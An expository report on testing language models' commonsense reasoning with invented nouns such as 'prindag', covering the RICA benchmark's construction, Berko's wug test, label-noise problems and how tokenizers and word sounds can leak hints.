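# Testing commonsense reasoning in language models with invented nouns

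## What the probes test and why familiar objects get in the way

Commonsense tests with invented nouns measure whether a language model can apply a general rule about the world to things it has never read about. For example, most people would easily answer yes to both "Does a thimble fit inside an elephant?" and "If a prindag is smaller than a fluberg, does a prindag fit inside a fluberg?" These can be quite different tasks for a language model, because its training text often mentions thimbles and elephants but never mentions prindags.

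The four nouns come from *RICA* (2020), by Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, a benchmark that tests rules such as "smaller objects cannot contain larger objects". This rule implies that the larger fluberg cannot fit inside the smaller prindag, but not that the prindag can fit inside the fluberg, which might be solid. A careful test sentence therefore makes a comparative claim, that the smaller object is *more likely* to fit inside the larger one than the other way round.

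A model could answer "yes" to the thimble question in several ways, and the answer alone doesn't show which one it used. Its training text may contain the answer or a close variant. The model may have learned that thimbles are tiny and elephants are huge, and combined those facts with the rule about size. Or the words "thimble", "inside" and "elephant" may just appear with "yes" more often than with "no" in the training text.

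Recall here means giving an answer that the training text already supplied about the things named in the question. Inference means working the answer out from what the question states and a general rule. A model can answer the thimble question by recall, inference or a mixture of the two. The prindag question rules out recall because the model has no stored facts about prindags. It has to infer the answer from the one fact it has just read, that the prindag is smaller.

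In this report, a principle is a commonsense rule that holds for any object of the right kind (RICA calls it an axiom). A probe is one test item, with a premise about some entities and a conclusion for the model to complete or judge. An invented noun such as "prindag" names a novel entity, which is one the model can't have learned any facts about.

### Two kinds of language model

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict missing or next words, before any training on the test at hand. Some models are designed to predict missing words and others to predict the next word, which affects how a tester can put a question to the model.

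BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked-word model. During training, it learns to fill in words hidden from sentences, using the text on both sides of each gap. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a next-word model. It reads from left to right and predicts each word from the words before it. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-2 and four masked-word models, including BERT.

One of their probes says that a prindag is lighter than a fluberg and concludes that it should float either more or less than a fluberg. With BERT, the tester hides the comparative word and checks whether the model gives "more" or "less" the higher probability. GPT-2 cannot look ahead to the end of the sentence, so the tester writes the sentence out both ways and compares the probabilities of the two complete versions. The probability of a sentence of *n* words is a product,

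P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a word given everything before it. The two versions are identical up to "more" or "less", so those early factors cancel, and the comparison rests on that one word and the few that come after it.

Neither procedure requires the model to hold a conversation, which mattered in 2020 because models could barely do so. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test next-word models further trained to follow instructions. With these models, the tester can ask the question and read the reply.

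### The wug test

The method is much older than language models. In 1958 the psycholinguist Jean Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, asked whether young children have rules of grammar or only a stock of forms they have heard. A child who says "witches" may have memorised that plural, but a child who says "gutches" cannot have, because Berko invented the word "gutch".

Berko put nonsense words on picture cards and showed them to children aged four to seven. The experimenter pointed to a birdlike creature on the best-known card and said "This is a wug", then pointed to two of them and left the child to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Ninety-one percent of the children said "wugs".

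A few of the cards used real words. Shown a glass and then two, 91% of the children said "glasses". Berko modelled the invented word "tass" on "glass", and it takes the same ending, but only 36% said "tasses". Most of the others confidently said "one tass, two tass". The past tense showed the same pattern, with 73% producing "melted" but only 33% producing "motted". Anyone who tested only the real words would have concluded that these children knew a rule that most of them did not know.

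First-graders did much better than preschoolers on "glasses" (99% against 75%). On "tasses" they scored 39% against the preschoolers' 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older children had learned the word "glasses", but there is little sign that they had also learned the rule.

Berko also checked whether children could give the right answer without knowing the rule. The plural of "wug" ends in a *z* sound, and English does not permit an *s* sound directly after the *g* at the end of a word. A child who knew only that the plural ends in some kind of hiss would therefore say "wugs" correctly, without a rule for choosing between the two sounds. To test for this, Berko included "kra", "tor" and "lun", after which English permits either sound. Between 79% and 86% of the children got these right, and the rest left the word unchanged; none added an *s* sound. This is an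 early case of what the literature on language models calls a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without using the principle under test. Inventing the word prevented children from remembering its plural, but Berko needed the additional words to rule out the shortcut.

Researchers have since given wug tests to language models. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) reports that ChatGPT inflected invented words less well than people did and was biased towards real words, especially in languages with more training text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used a newer version of the test in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, and found that the size of a language's community predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information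 for Allomorph Selection?* (September 2026) applied Berko's logic to the choice between "a" and "an", using made-up tokens (the units of text a model takes as input) instead of made-up words.

A model that handles a new word correctly may have applied a rule, or it may have copied the pattern of similar words it had already learned, a possibility Berko's wording doesn't cover. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested both explanations by giving made-up adjectives such as "pepulative" to GPT-J, an open next-word model, and comparing its choice of noun ending (*-ity* or *-ness*) with the predictions of rule-based and analogy-based models. The study favours analogy. So a correct answer about a novel item is good evidence that the model didn't recall that item, but weaker evidence that it applied a rule.

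### Learning a single new word

Zhou and colleagues cite Carey and Bartlett's *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), rather than Berko, as their precedent for novel entities. The study tested how much a child picks up from hearing a word once. The word was "chromium", a real word the children did not know, which the experimenters used as the name for olive green. A nursery teacher used it in an ordinary request: "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The 19 three-year-olds could carry out the request without paying attention to the new word.

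About half of them learned something anyway and still remembered it a week or more later, though their knowledge was usually incomplete. Some children accepted that chromium was a colour without knowing which one. Others seemed to have grasped that olive has its own name but could not produce it. After two more encounters, ten weeks on, only one child had fully mapped the word onto olive green.

The study also shows why a test with new words needs a baseline. When the experimenter asked for "the chromium one" after a single exposure, 8 of the 19 children chose olive. But so did 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word, presumably because olive looked like the odd one out. The experimenters also asked about a nonsense word, "tearval", and credited a child with knowing that chromium is a colour only if the same child denied that tearval is one.

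Carey and Bartlett's study is a fairly distant precursor of the commonsense probe. They measured whether a child remembered part of a word's meaning for a week. A probe about prindags doesn't require this, since the premise with the relevant fact is in the sentence. Berko's argument about "witches" and "gutches" is much closer to what the probes do.

### What replacement removes and what it leaves

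The probes still differ from the wug test in one major way. A child could apply Berko's rules without knowing what a wug is, because the rules were about the form of a word. A commonsense principle is about the thing the word stands for, so each probe needs a premise that gives some information about that thing.

Replacing "thimble" with "prindag" means the model can no longer use what it had stored about the object, such as its size, weight, material and use, or any sentence in the training text that happened to state the answer. The rest of the probe stays the same. "Smaller", "lighter", "float", "fit" and "so" keep their ordinary meanings, which the model needs to follow the sentence. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave the principle out of the text, so the model has to supply it from its training.

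These probes stop a model from using what it remembers about particular objects, but the model still has to remember general rules, so the probes don't test reasoning without memory.

Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, give the example of a speaker who prefers Dubai to New York because they hate snowy winters. A reader who knows the two climates learns nothing about Dubai from the word "because". If the cities are called X and Y, however, "because" is the reader's only evidence that X has no snowy winters, and replacing it with "however" reverses the conclusion. Removing the facts about the cities therefore isolates the meaning of the connecting word. Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models on such sentences, mainly from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and the models did significantly better when the sentences named real entities.

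Some unwanted cues also remain after the nouns are replaced. "Lighter" and "float" often occur together in ordinary writing, so a model might favour "float more" because of that association, without using any principle about weight. Berko's test with "wugs" has the same problem. An invented noun may also suggest a meaning if its spelling resembles that of real words.

The thimble and prindag questions at the top of this section are also not a fair match, because only the prindag question includes a premise about size. If a model got the thimble question right and the prindag question wrong, the reason might be the unfamiliar noun or the longer sentence. A proper comparison includes the premise in both questions ("a thimble is smaller than an elephant, so...") and changes only the nouns.

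### Why the difference matters

People ask language models about things that no training text describes, such as a machine part designed last month or the furniture in a flat they have just rented. A model that answers questions about size by recall may do well with familiar objects such as thimbles, but it has no facts about these new ones to recall. It could answer from the measurements alone if it applied the principle.

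Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to whether a model generalises. The standard check is to keep the test questions out of the training data, but Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this is no longer reasonably possible with trillions of words of training text. An invented noun avoids part of the problem, because at least the entity is new.

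Ruis and colleagues also found evidence that recall and inference use training text differently. They asked Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. For every document in a sample of 5 million from the training data, they then estimated how much it had raised or lowered the probability of the model's response. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents instead tended to demonstrate a method, and the same ones often influenced responses to many questions of the same type. The study covered only simple mathematics (two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations), so it doesn't show whether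 commonsense principles work the same way. But it does suggest that there is a real difference between recall and inference in how these models produce answers.

In practice the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*MemoReason*, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones of the same type. They then asked nine models matching questions about both versions. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, all weaker than the best public models of December 2026. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, every model did worse on the fictitious version, although both versions contained the information needed to answer. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on questions that required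 inference other than arithmetic or ordering dates.

If the models had been recalling stored answers instead of reasoning, their wrong answers on the fictitious documents should often have been the correct answers from the real ones. Tighidet and colleagues found that this rarely happened. Familiar names seem to make the reasoning itself easier without revealing the answer, so a model whose score falls when the nouns change was not necessarily relying on recall before.

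## How a commonsense principle becomes a set of test sentences

Zhou and colleagues wanted thousands of probes, with each principle worded in many ways, so that a model could not pass by getting just one wording right. To produce that many, they wrote their principles as logical formulas with slots, filled most of the slots from existing databases, and generated much of the English automatically.

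The final version of RICA, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2021, contains 257,000 statements generated from 43,000 principles. Crowd workers checked 10,000 of them. A separate set of 1,600 statements comes from 80 principles that people wrote by hand.

### Predicates and templates

The formulas use three predicates, which are basic claims with gaps to fill:

- PROP(A, *m*, *x*) means that property *m* of A has the value *x*. For example, A's material is glass.
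- REL(A, B, *n*) means that A stands in relation *n* to B. For example, A is B's lawyer.
- COMP(*o*, *x*, *y*) means that value *x* is *o* than value *y*, where *o* is a word such as "more", "better" or "easier".

Zhou and colleagues combined these into five logical templates, each with a premise and a conclusion.

| Template | Premise | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B have different values of a property | A and B differ on a second property | A is glass and B is stone, so A is more transparent |
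| 2 | A has some relation to B | A and B differ on a property | A is B's priest, so A prays more |
| 3 | A has a property that B lacks | A and B differ on a second property | A made the varsity team and B didn't, so A is more skilled |
| 4 | A and B differ in degree on a property | A and B differ on a second property | A concentrates better than B, so A is more effective |
| 5 | Something is true of A now | Something was true of A before | A turned on the heater, so A was cold before |

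The principle about size and fitting uses template 4. With ∧ for "and" and → for "if... then", the template is

PROP(A, *m*, *x*) ∧ PROP(B, *m*, *y*) ∧ COMP(*o*, *x*, *y*) → PROP(A, *n*, *x*) ∧ PROP(B, *n*, *y*) ∧ COMP(*o*, *x*, *y*).

Here *m* is size and *n* is the chance of fitting inside the other object. Read strictly, the formula is wrong because it uses *x* for both A's size and A's chance of fitting, and it uses the same comparison word on both sides, although the premise needs "smaller" and the conclusion needs "more". A correct version would use new values and a second comparison word in the conclusion. The templates are patterns for building sentences, and a theorem prover could not use them as they stand.

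Filling in the properties and comparison words turns a template into a principle. A and B remain placeholders until the last step, which replaces them with random strings.

### Where the principles come from

Zhou and colleagues call their lists of fillers knowledge tables. They took most of the entries from two databases, ConceptNet and ATOMIC. ConceptNet links everyday concepts by relations such as "has property", "capable of" and "used for". ATOMIC lists common events involving people, with each event's likely causes and effects and what it suggests about those people.

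The researchers wrote 11 recipes for collecting fillers. For one, they took a list of materials, looked up a property of each in ConceptNet (glass is clear), and then used a "not made of" link to find a contrasting material (wood). This gives the principle that if A is glass and B is wood, A is clearer. For another, they took occupations from Wikipedia and looked up what people in them do, which gave the principle that priests pray more. They used ATOMIC for principles such as "if A forces something upon B, A is pushier than B". A few recipes didn't need either database. One paired school grades, so that a first-grader is younger than a third-grader, and another paired places by latitude.

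The large set is mostly about animals and people, because one recipe about animals and three about ATOMIC events produced roughly 10,000 principles each, or about 40,000 of the 43,000. The three recipes about materials and the uses of objects produced only about 330. The website of INK Lab, the University of Southern California group behind RICA, lists a split of 30% physical, 30% material, 30% social and 10% temporal next to the 257,000 total, but that split describes the handwritten set.

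Some of the collected principles are odd. One example in the paper is that if A can tie a knot and B can't, then A is more elastic than B, although ordinary string ties knots well and barely stretches. Another is that if A is more square than B, then A is better at dividing two spaces. The recipe involved looking up adjectives in ConceptNet, and my best guess is that word senses got mixed up, since "elastic" and "square" are also nouns.

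Newer language models can write principles directly. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b to do this, but some of the principles still overgeneralised. In a small sample checked by hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had typically given the overgeneralised ones low ratings for factuality, so a second model may be able to filter some of them out.

The next step is to turn each principle into English. In the 2020 version, Zhou and colleagues wrote a sentence pattern by hand for each template. For the large set, they trained BART, a model that rewrites one piece of text as another, on 200 pairs of formulas and sentences, then used it to convert the remaining formulas.

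### When "more" must become "less"

A variant rewords a probe but tests the same principle, and the correct answer changes if the rewording requires it. Zhou and colleagues made variants with three basic operations (negation, antonym and paraphrase) and four combinations of them, which gives eight wordings including the original.

One commonsense principle is that if A is smaller than B, A is more likely to fit into B than B is to fit into A. The premise stays the same in every row below.

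| Operation | Conclusion, with the comparison word missing | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A is ___ likely to fit into B | more |
| Negation | A is ___ likely not to fit into B | less |
| Antonym | A is ___ likely to contain B | less |
| Paraphrase | A is ___ likely to be put into B | more |
| Paraphrased antonym | A is ___ likely to hold B inside | less |
| Negated antonym | A is ___ likely not to contain B | more |
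| Negated paraphrase | A is ___ likely not to be put into B | less |
| Negated, paraphrased antonym | A is ___ likely not to hold B inside | more |

Negating a sentence or replacing a word with its antonym reverses the answer, so doing both restores it. A good paraphrase doesn't change the answer. "Put into" is a slightly risky substitute for "fit into" because the answer then also depends on what people want to do with the object.

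Swapping A and B also reverses the answer. The swap can go in the premise ("B is smaller than A, so A is *less* likely to fit into B") or in the conclusion ("A is smaller than B, so B is *less* likely to fit into A"). Swapping in both places would only exchange the names, so there are three useful orders, which gives 8 × 3 = 24 variants. The correct word is "more" if the total number of negations, antonyms and swaps is even, and "less" otherwise. Each word is correct in 12 variants, so a model that always answers "more" gets half of them right.

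The temporal principles involve only one entity, so there is no second entity to swap it with. As a result, 60 principles in the handwritten set have 24 variants each and the other 20 have 8 each, for a total of 1,600 statements. The large set has only about six variants per principle.

### "Not more" is weaker than "less"

Zhou and colleagues describe the variants of a principle as logically equivalent. Whether they are depends on where the "not" goes.

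In the table above, "not" applies to the fitting. The probability that something doesn't fit is one minus the probability that it does, so

P(A fits into B) > P(B fits into A) exactly when P(A doesn't fit into B) < P(B doesn't fit into A).

These two claims are equivalent, and the rewording is safe.

Many of the actual sentences instead attach "not" to the comparison. The paper prints all 24 variants of a principle about width. In the original, A is wider than B and so finds it *harder* to slip through cracks, while in the negated variant A does *not* find it *easier*. INK Lab's website has a similar example, in which A is glass, B is stone and the model must complete "A is not ___ transparent than B".

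"Not easier" is a weaker claim than "harder", because it is also true when the two are equal. The original therefore implies the variant, but not vice versa. This affects 12 of the 24 variants.

The answer key is valid as long as the action is harder for one of A and B than for the other. If it is harder for A, then "not easier" is true and "not harder" is false, so only one answer is right. If it is equally hard for both, both answers are true. For example, a door and a wardrobe are equally unlikely to slip through a crack in the floor, so doing so is neither harder nor easier for the wider one.

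The swap has a similar problem on paper. Zhou and colleagues define it by the rule MORE(A, B) = ¬MORE(B, A), where ¬ means "not". If A and B are equal, the left side is false and the right side is true, so the rule fails. They apply the same rule to relations such as parenthood, where it fails for any two strangers: B is not A's parent, but that doesn't make A the parent of B. The rule that does hold is

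MORE(A, B) = LESS(B, A).

The printed variants follow this second rule by swapping the names and replacing the comparison word with its opposite. "A finds it harder than B" becomes "B finds it easier than A", which means the same thing even if ties are possible. Swapping the names in the premise describes a new situation, "B is wider than A", but the variant still tests the same principle, because the principle is supposed to hold for any two objects.

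So the swap preserves meaning in practice, even though its definition is faulty, and about half of the variants are somewhat weaker than the original. Neither fault matters much if the principle guarantees a difference between A and B, but many of the principles don't guarantee one.

### Most principles have exceptions

In the probe from the previous section, a prindag is lighter than a fluberg and so should float more. Whether something floats depends on its average density, which is its mass divided by its volume. A steel bolt sinks and a log floats, even though the bolt is lighter.

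The principle works if the two objects are the same size, and most people probably read it that way. Without that assumption, being lighter is weak evidence about density. Since

log(mass) = log(density) + log(volume),

an object can be light because it is small or because it isn't dense, and everyday objects vary much more in volume than in density. A wardrobe has millions of times the volume of a pea, while steel is only about eight times as dense as water. If density and volume were unrelated, the lighter of two random objects would be the less dense one only slightly more often than not. If bigger objects also tend to be hollow, even that slight tendency could disappear.

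Many of the handwritten principles have exceptions of this kind.

| Principle | Exception |
|---|---|
| Hotter things are easier to melt | A warm steel pan and a cold block of butter |
| Denser things are harder to pierce | Lead is denser than steel but much softer |
| Concrete things are heavier than paper ones | A chip of concrete and a stack of newspapers |
| Metal things are harder to fold than cloth ones | Kitchen foil and a thick canvas mat |
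| Taller things cast longer shadows | An adult at noon and a child at sunset |
| Teachers are better informed than their pupils | A driving instructor and a surgeon learning to drive |

Some commonsense principles have hardly any exceptions. For example, honey is more viscous than water, and metal conducts electricity better than dirt. The principle that smaller objects fit into larger ones falls between these and principles with many exceptions. If two solid bricks differ in size, neither fits into the other. A larger object can fit into a smaller one only if it is soft, like a sleeping bag that is larger than its sack when spread out.

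A rule that normally holds but allows exceptions is called a default. Defaults behave differently from the "if... then" of the templates. In standard logic, if P implies Q, then P together with any further fact still implies Q. With a default, a further fact can cancel the conclusion. For example, "A is lighter than B" suggests that A floats better, but "A is lighter than B, and A is a bolt and B is a log" does not. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found a similar effect with questions from commonsense benchmarks. Both people and models changed how plausible they rated an answer when they were given arguments for or against it written by a language model.

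Invented nouns help because nobody can think of an exception involving prindags in particular, so a reader has only the default to go on. But a reader also can't use knowledge of the objects to check that the default applies. A model that can apply some physics might reasonably answer "it depends on their sizes", and a choice between "more" and "less" doesn't allow that answer. Changing the premise to "a prindag is the same size as a fluberg but lighter" would fix this probe but make the sentence longer.

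### How people checked the labels

Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers check 10,000 statements. The workers saw each statement next to a copy with the opposite comparison word and chose which one followed common sense. Two workers judged each pair, which took an estimated 20 seconds. If they disagreed, three more workers voted and the majority decided. About 2,500 pairs went to this second round, and the vote reversed the original label for about 300 of them.

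Zhou and colleagues report agreement of 0.72 and 0.52 for the two rounds, measured by Fleiss' kappa. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the workers always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the number of disputed pairs if it describes the first round. Two workers who disagree on 25% of pairs have an observed agreement of 0.75. With two options, chance agreement is at least 0.5, so kappa can be at most (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A kappa of 0.72 would require them to disagree on no more than 14% of pairs. It's safer to assume that the first-round kappa was around 0.5, which is usually considered moderate.

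The number of disputes also understates how many statements are unclear. Suppose that 60% of people would choose "more" for some statement and 40% would choose "less". Two random workers would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and the statement would then pass the first round. In 16% of all cases, they would agree on the less popular answer. If the statement goes to three new workers, their majority picks the less popular answer about 35% of the time. Either way, the final label looks the same as one that everyone agreed on.

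The check doesn't show why workers disagreed. Some may have misread a double negative, and others may have thought of an exception. *Lost in Inference* (2024) cites earlier research which found that annotators of language datasets often disagree about labels because there is no single right answer, rather than because they were careless.

More direct evidence exists for commonsense questions from RICA's two main sources. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 questions from Social IQa, which draws on ATOMIC, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, which draws on ConceptNet. People rated how plausible each answer was on its own, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). In 22.4% of the questions, the official answer did not get the highest rating. One question asked how Ash would feel after retaking a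 failed test and doing well. People rated "proud" highest, but that was not the official answer. Most of the problem questions were ambiguous or had answers that didn't fit the wording.

### What unclear labels do to a score

People and models both did worse on the questions that Palta and colleagues flagged. On Social IQa, people matched the official answer on 71% of flagged questions and 94% of the others, while GPT-4 matched it on 54% of flagged questions and 90% of the others. Anyone who saw only the total score would have blamed all of GPT-4's lost points on poor reasoning.

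For a two-way choice like RICA's, the effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. If a model truly gets a share *a* of the items right, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's answers, its expected score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With 3% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that guesses still scores 50%. Wrong labels therefore lower high scores but barely change scores near 50%. They can't explain why the models of 2021 scored close to 50% on RICA, since half the labels would have to be wrong to bring a perfect model down that far. People scored 91.7%, according to INK Lab's leaderboard.

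The problem is more serious for strong models, because label errors make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up a range of older benchmarks and found that, on most of them, bad labels or bad questions caused most of the models' apparent errors. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence. After experts corrected the labels of 211 items, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers changed from wrong to right, and 5 changed from right to wrong.

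Items without a clear answer can distort scores in either direction. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) examined HellaSwag, a popular commonsense benchmark in which models choose the best ending for a short passage. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the annotator, they found more than one correct ending in 8% of the questions. A model can lose points on these questions for choosing a good ending. If none of the endings is good, a model can gain points by avoiding the worst ones. Chizhov and colleagues recommend that the correct option fit substantially better than the others. A probe about lighter things floating more would probably not meet this standard.

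Strong models can also help find the bad items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, not including RICA. Better models are more likely to match the official answer on a sound item, but less likely to when the item is mislabelled. Of the 200 items this method ranked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' verdicts.

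Two of the causes Land and Bikel identified are also risks for RICA: labels assigned by a mechanical rule, like the reversals of "more" and "less", and errors copied from a source dataset. They also found items with no single defensible answer. They note that such items make poor test questions but may still be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples.

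## Choosing invented nouns and checking that they carry no answer

Once a principle is worded, A and B need names. Each name should be new to the model and give no hint about what it stands for, but it shouldn't be so strange that the model has trouble reading it. These aims conflict to some extent, because a made-up word that looks like English is easier to read but may also hint more at a meaning.

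### Where the nouns come from

Zhou and colleagues generated random strings of 3 to 12 letters that, by their account, don't occur in the models' training data. This is plausible for the longest strings, since 12 letters allow about 95 million billion combinations. But three letters allow only 17,576, and most of those are probably in use as abbreviations or usernames. The published examples, "prindag" and "fluberg", are also much easier to pronounce than most random strings, so someone may have picked them by hand.

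*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) uses four invented nouns common in research on children: "wug", "dax", "blicket" and "fep". The benchmark tests whether a model that reads "a wug is a robin" will conclude that a wug can fly.

A third option is software that makes pronounceable words. Wuggy, which Keuleers and Brysbaert released in 2010, keeps a real word's syllable structure and swaps some of its parts for others common in the language. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason used it in *Words that make SENSE* (2026) to produce words such as "sweadles" and "crilollering". UniPseudo, a newer generator, chains short letter sequences found in real words. There are also ready-made lists, such as the ARC Nonword Database, which has 358,534 one-syllable entries. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) drew on this database and replaced each word only with a pseudoword of the same grammatical type.

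### How a model reads a word it has never seen

Most language models use a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, and have a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A common word is usually one token. The tokenizer cuts an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, down to single letters if necessary, so the model receives even an invented noun as a series of familiar parts.

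Many tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. Its list starts with single characters. An algorithm finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges it into a new piece, and repeats this thousands of times. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new word. Here is how a toy tokenizer with only four merges would process "fluberg":

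| Merge | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | f · l · u · b · e · r · g |
| e + r | f · l · u · b · er · g |
| f + l | fl · u · b · er · g |
| er + g | fl · u · b · erg |
| b + erg | fl · u · berg |

The model would receive "fl", "u" and "berg". The word "fluberg" does not appear in its training data, but "berg" may appear there as part of "iceberg", which could suggest the answer in a probe about whether flubergs float. A real tokenizer has many thousands of merges and may split the word differently.

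Small differences in spelling can change how a tokenizer splits a word. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", but "glisten" into "g" and "listen". It splits the invented Italian word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and *-etta* is an Italian ending for small things. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which probably give the model very little information.

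The tokens that make up an invented noun can affect a model's judgements. Chen and colleagues cite work by Haslett (2025) in which models overrated the similarity of words that shared a token, even when the token had no linguistic significance. A tester can run candidate nouns through the tokenizer and discard any with a token that hints at the answer, but has to repeat this for each different tokenizer.

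### Stock words are not new to the model

People still usually draw the wug as a bird, and Misra and colleagues note that the word appears on Wikipedia. "Dax" also appears in public text. Google's 2020 blog post *Measuring Compositional Generalization* quotes an example about learning the verb "dax" and then understanding "dax twice", and the DAX is Germany's main share index.

Whether an invented noun's associations matter depends on what the test compares. In the simpler COMPS items, the model reads either that a wug is a robin or that a wug is a penguin, and the test compares the probability of "can fly" after each. Since "wug" is in both versions, an association between wugs and flying should raise both probabilities and largely cancel out. In other items, the model reads that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin. The test then compares "a wug can fly" with "a dax can fly", and the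 same association favours the first.

Misra and colleagues checked for this by repeating the tests with new nouns of 4 to 8 letters that alternated consonants and vowels. On average, the models showed the same preference with both sets of nouns 80% of the time. Agreement was 93.1% on one-noun items and lower on two-noun items. This difference fits the reasoning above, but the models were also closer to guessing on the two-noun items, which would lower agreement whatever the nouns were.

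Misra and colleagues conclude that their choice of nouns caused no noteworthy bias. This seems right for the average scores, which were similar across sets of nouns. But one answer in five changed when only the nouns changed, compared with one in ten when "is a" became "is a type of". A model's answer to one item with one set of nouns is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do.

### What spelling and sound suggest

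Even a newly generated word carries information in its spelling. In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) studied CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that reads letters instead of word pieces. They gave it 40,000 real words, 40,000 random strings and 20,000 pseudowords, and found a direction in its vectors that separated the three groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median position along this direction was 0.75 for real words, 0.50 for pseudowords and 0.17 for random strings. Random strings ending in "s" formed their own cluster, closer to real words than most other random strings were, perhaps because the ending suggests a plural.

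So CharacterBERT is sensitive to how word-like a string is. That doesn't show that it would associate "prindag" with heaviness, and models that read word pieces may behave differently.

The sound of an invented noun may hint at the answer. When people are shown a spiky shape and a round one and asked which is "kiki" and which is "bouba", most say the spiky one is kiki. If models make similar associations, a noun's sound could suggest that an object is small, heavy or sharp, and many physical probes test such properties.

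Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni on 2,930 invented words. The models chose between opposites such as "big" and "small", and the answer key came from earlier research on how people rate sounds. The models' average score across written, phonetic and spoken versions of the words beat the baseline on 13 of the 19 pairs of opposites (68.4%). Chance alone would produce a count at least that high about 8% of the time if the pairs were independent, so the count alone isn't strong evidence. But the models did well on "sharp" versus "round", the best-known case of people linking sound to meaning.

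The effect is clearer when the words are designed to be suggestive. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025), in *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to invent words for 68 meanings in the language of a fictional tribe, using sounds that fit the meanings. For "movement" it proposed "looana". Czech and German speakers matched these words to their meanings more accurately than people had matched words from distant real languages, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more accurate still. A tester who asks a language model to name "a heavy object" may therefore get a name whose sound gives away the answer. It is safer to generate the names first and then assign them to objects at random.

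Gupta and colleagues found that invented words can carry unintended associations. They trained a small network to predict, from BERT's vector for a word, how strongly people connect the word with each of 11 senses and body parts. They then had 281 students choose the Wuggy words that best fitted each one. The students' choices correlated significantly with the predictions for 6 of the 11, most strongly for sensations inside the body (*r* = 0.73). But the target words for each sense were the 12 with the highest predictions from a pool that began with about 640,000 candidates, so a typical Wuggy word should suggest much less.

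### Evidence that ordinary pseudowords reveal little

In an October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that models are far less sensitive than people to the parts of invented words. They reused a 50-item experiment in which 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. They gave the same items to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and the Italian model Minerva-7B, all weaker than the best public models of December 2026.

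The models matched individual people's choices between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only Minerva was reliably above chance, and only with one of the two prompts. FastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences, matched people 66.3% of the time. That is close to the maximum, because people split roughly 70 to 30 on a typical item.

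In a second experiment, the models chose between two real words for one invented word. Four of the five models beat chance with at least one prompt, and GPT-4o's best result (59.7%) was slightly above fastText's 58.1%. The similarity of letter sequences predicted when fastText would agree with people, but of the five models, it predicted agreement only for DeepSeek-R1.

A model could disagree with people because it has its own associations with the invented nouns, and those could also distort a probe. Consistency across repeated runs gives some idea of how strong these associations are. With the basic prompt in the first experiment, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on 32% of items, barely more than the 25% expected from coin tosses. DeepSeek-V3 did so on 52%, which may reflect some stable associations or just a tendency to choose one side.

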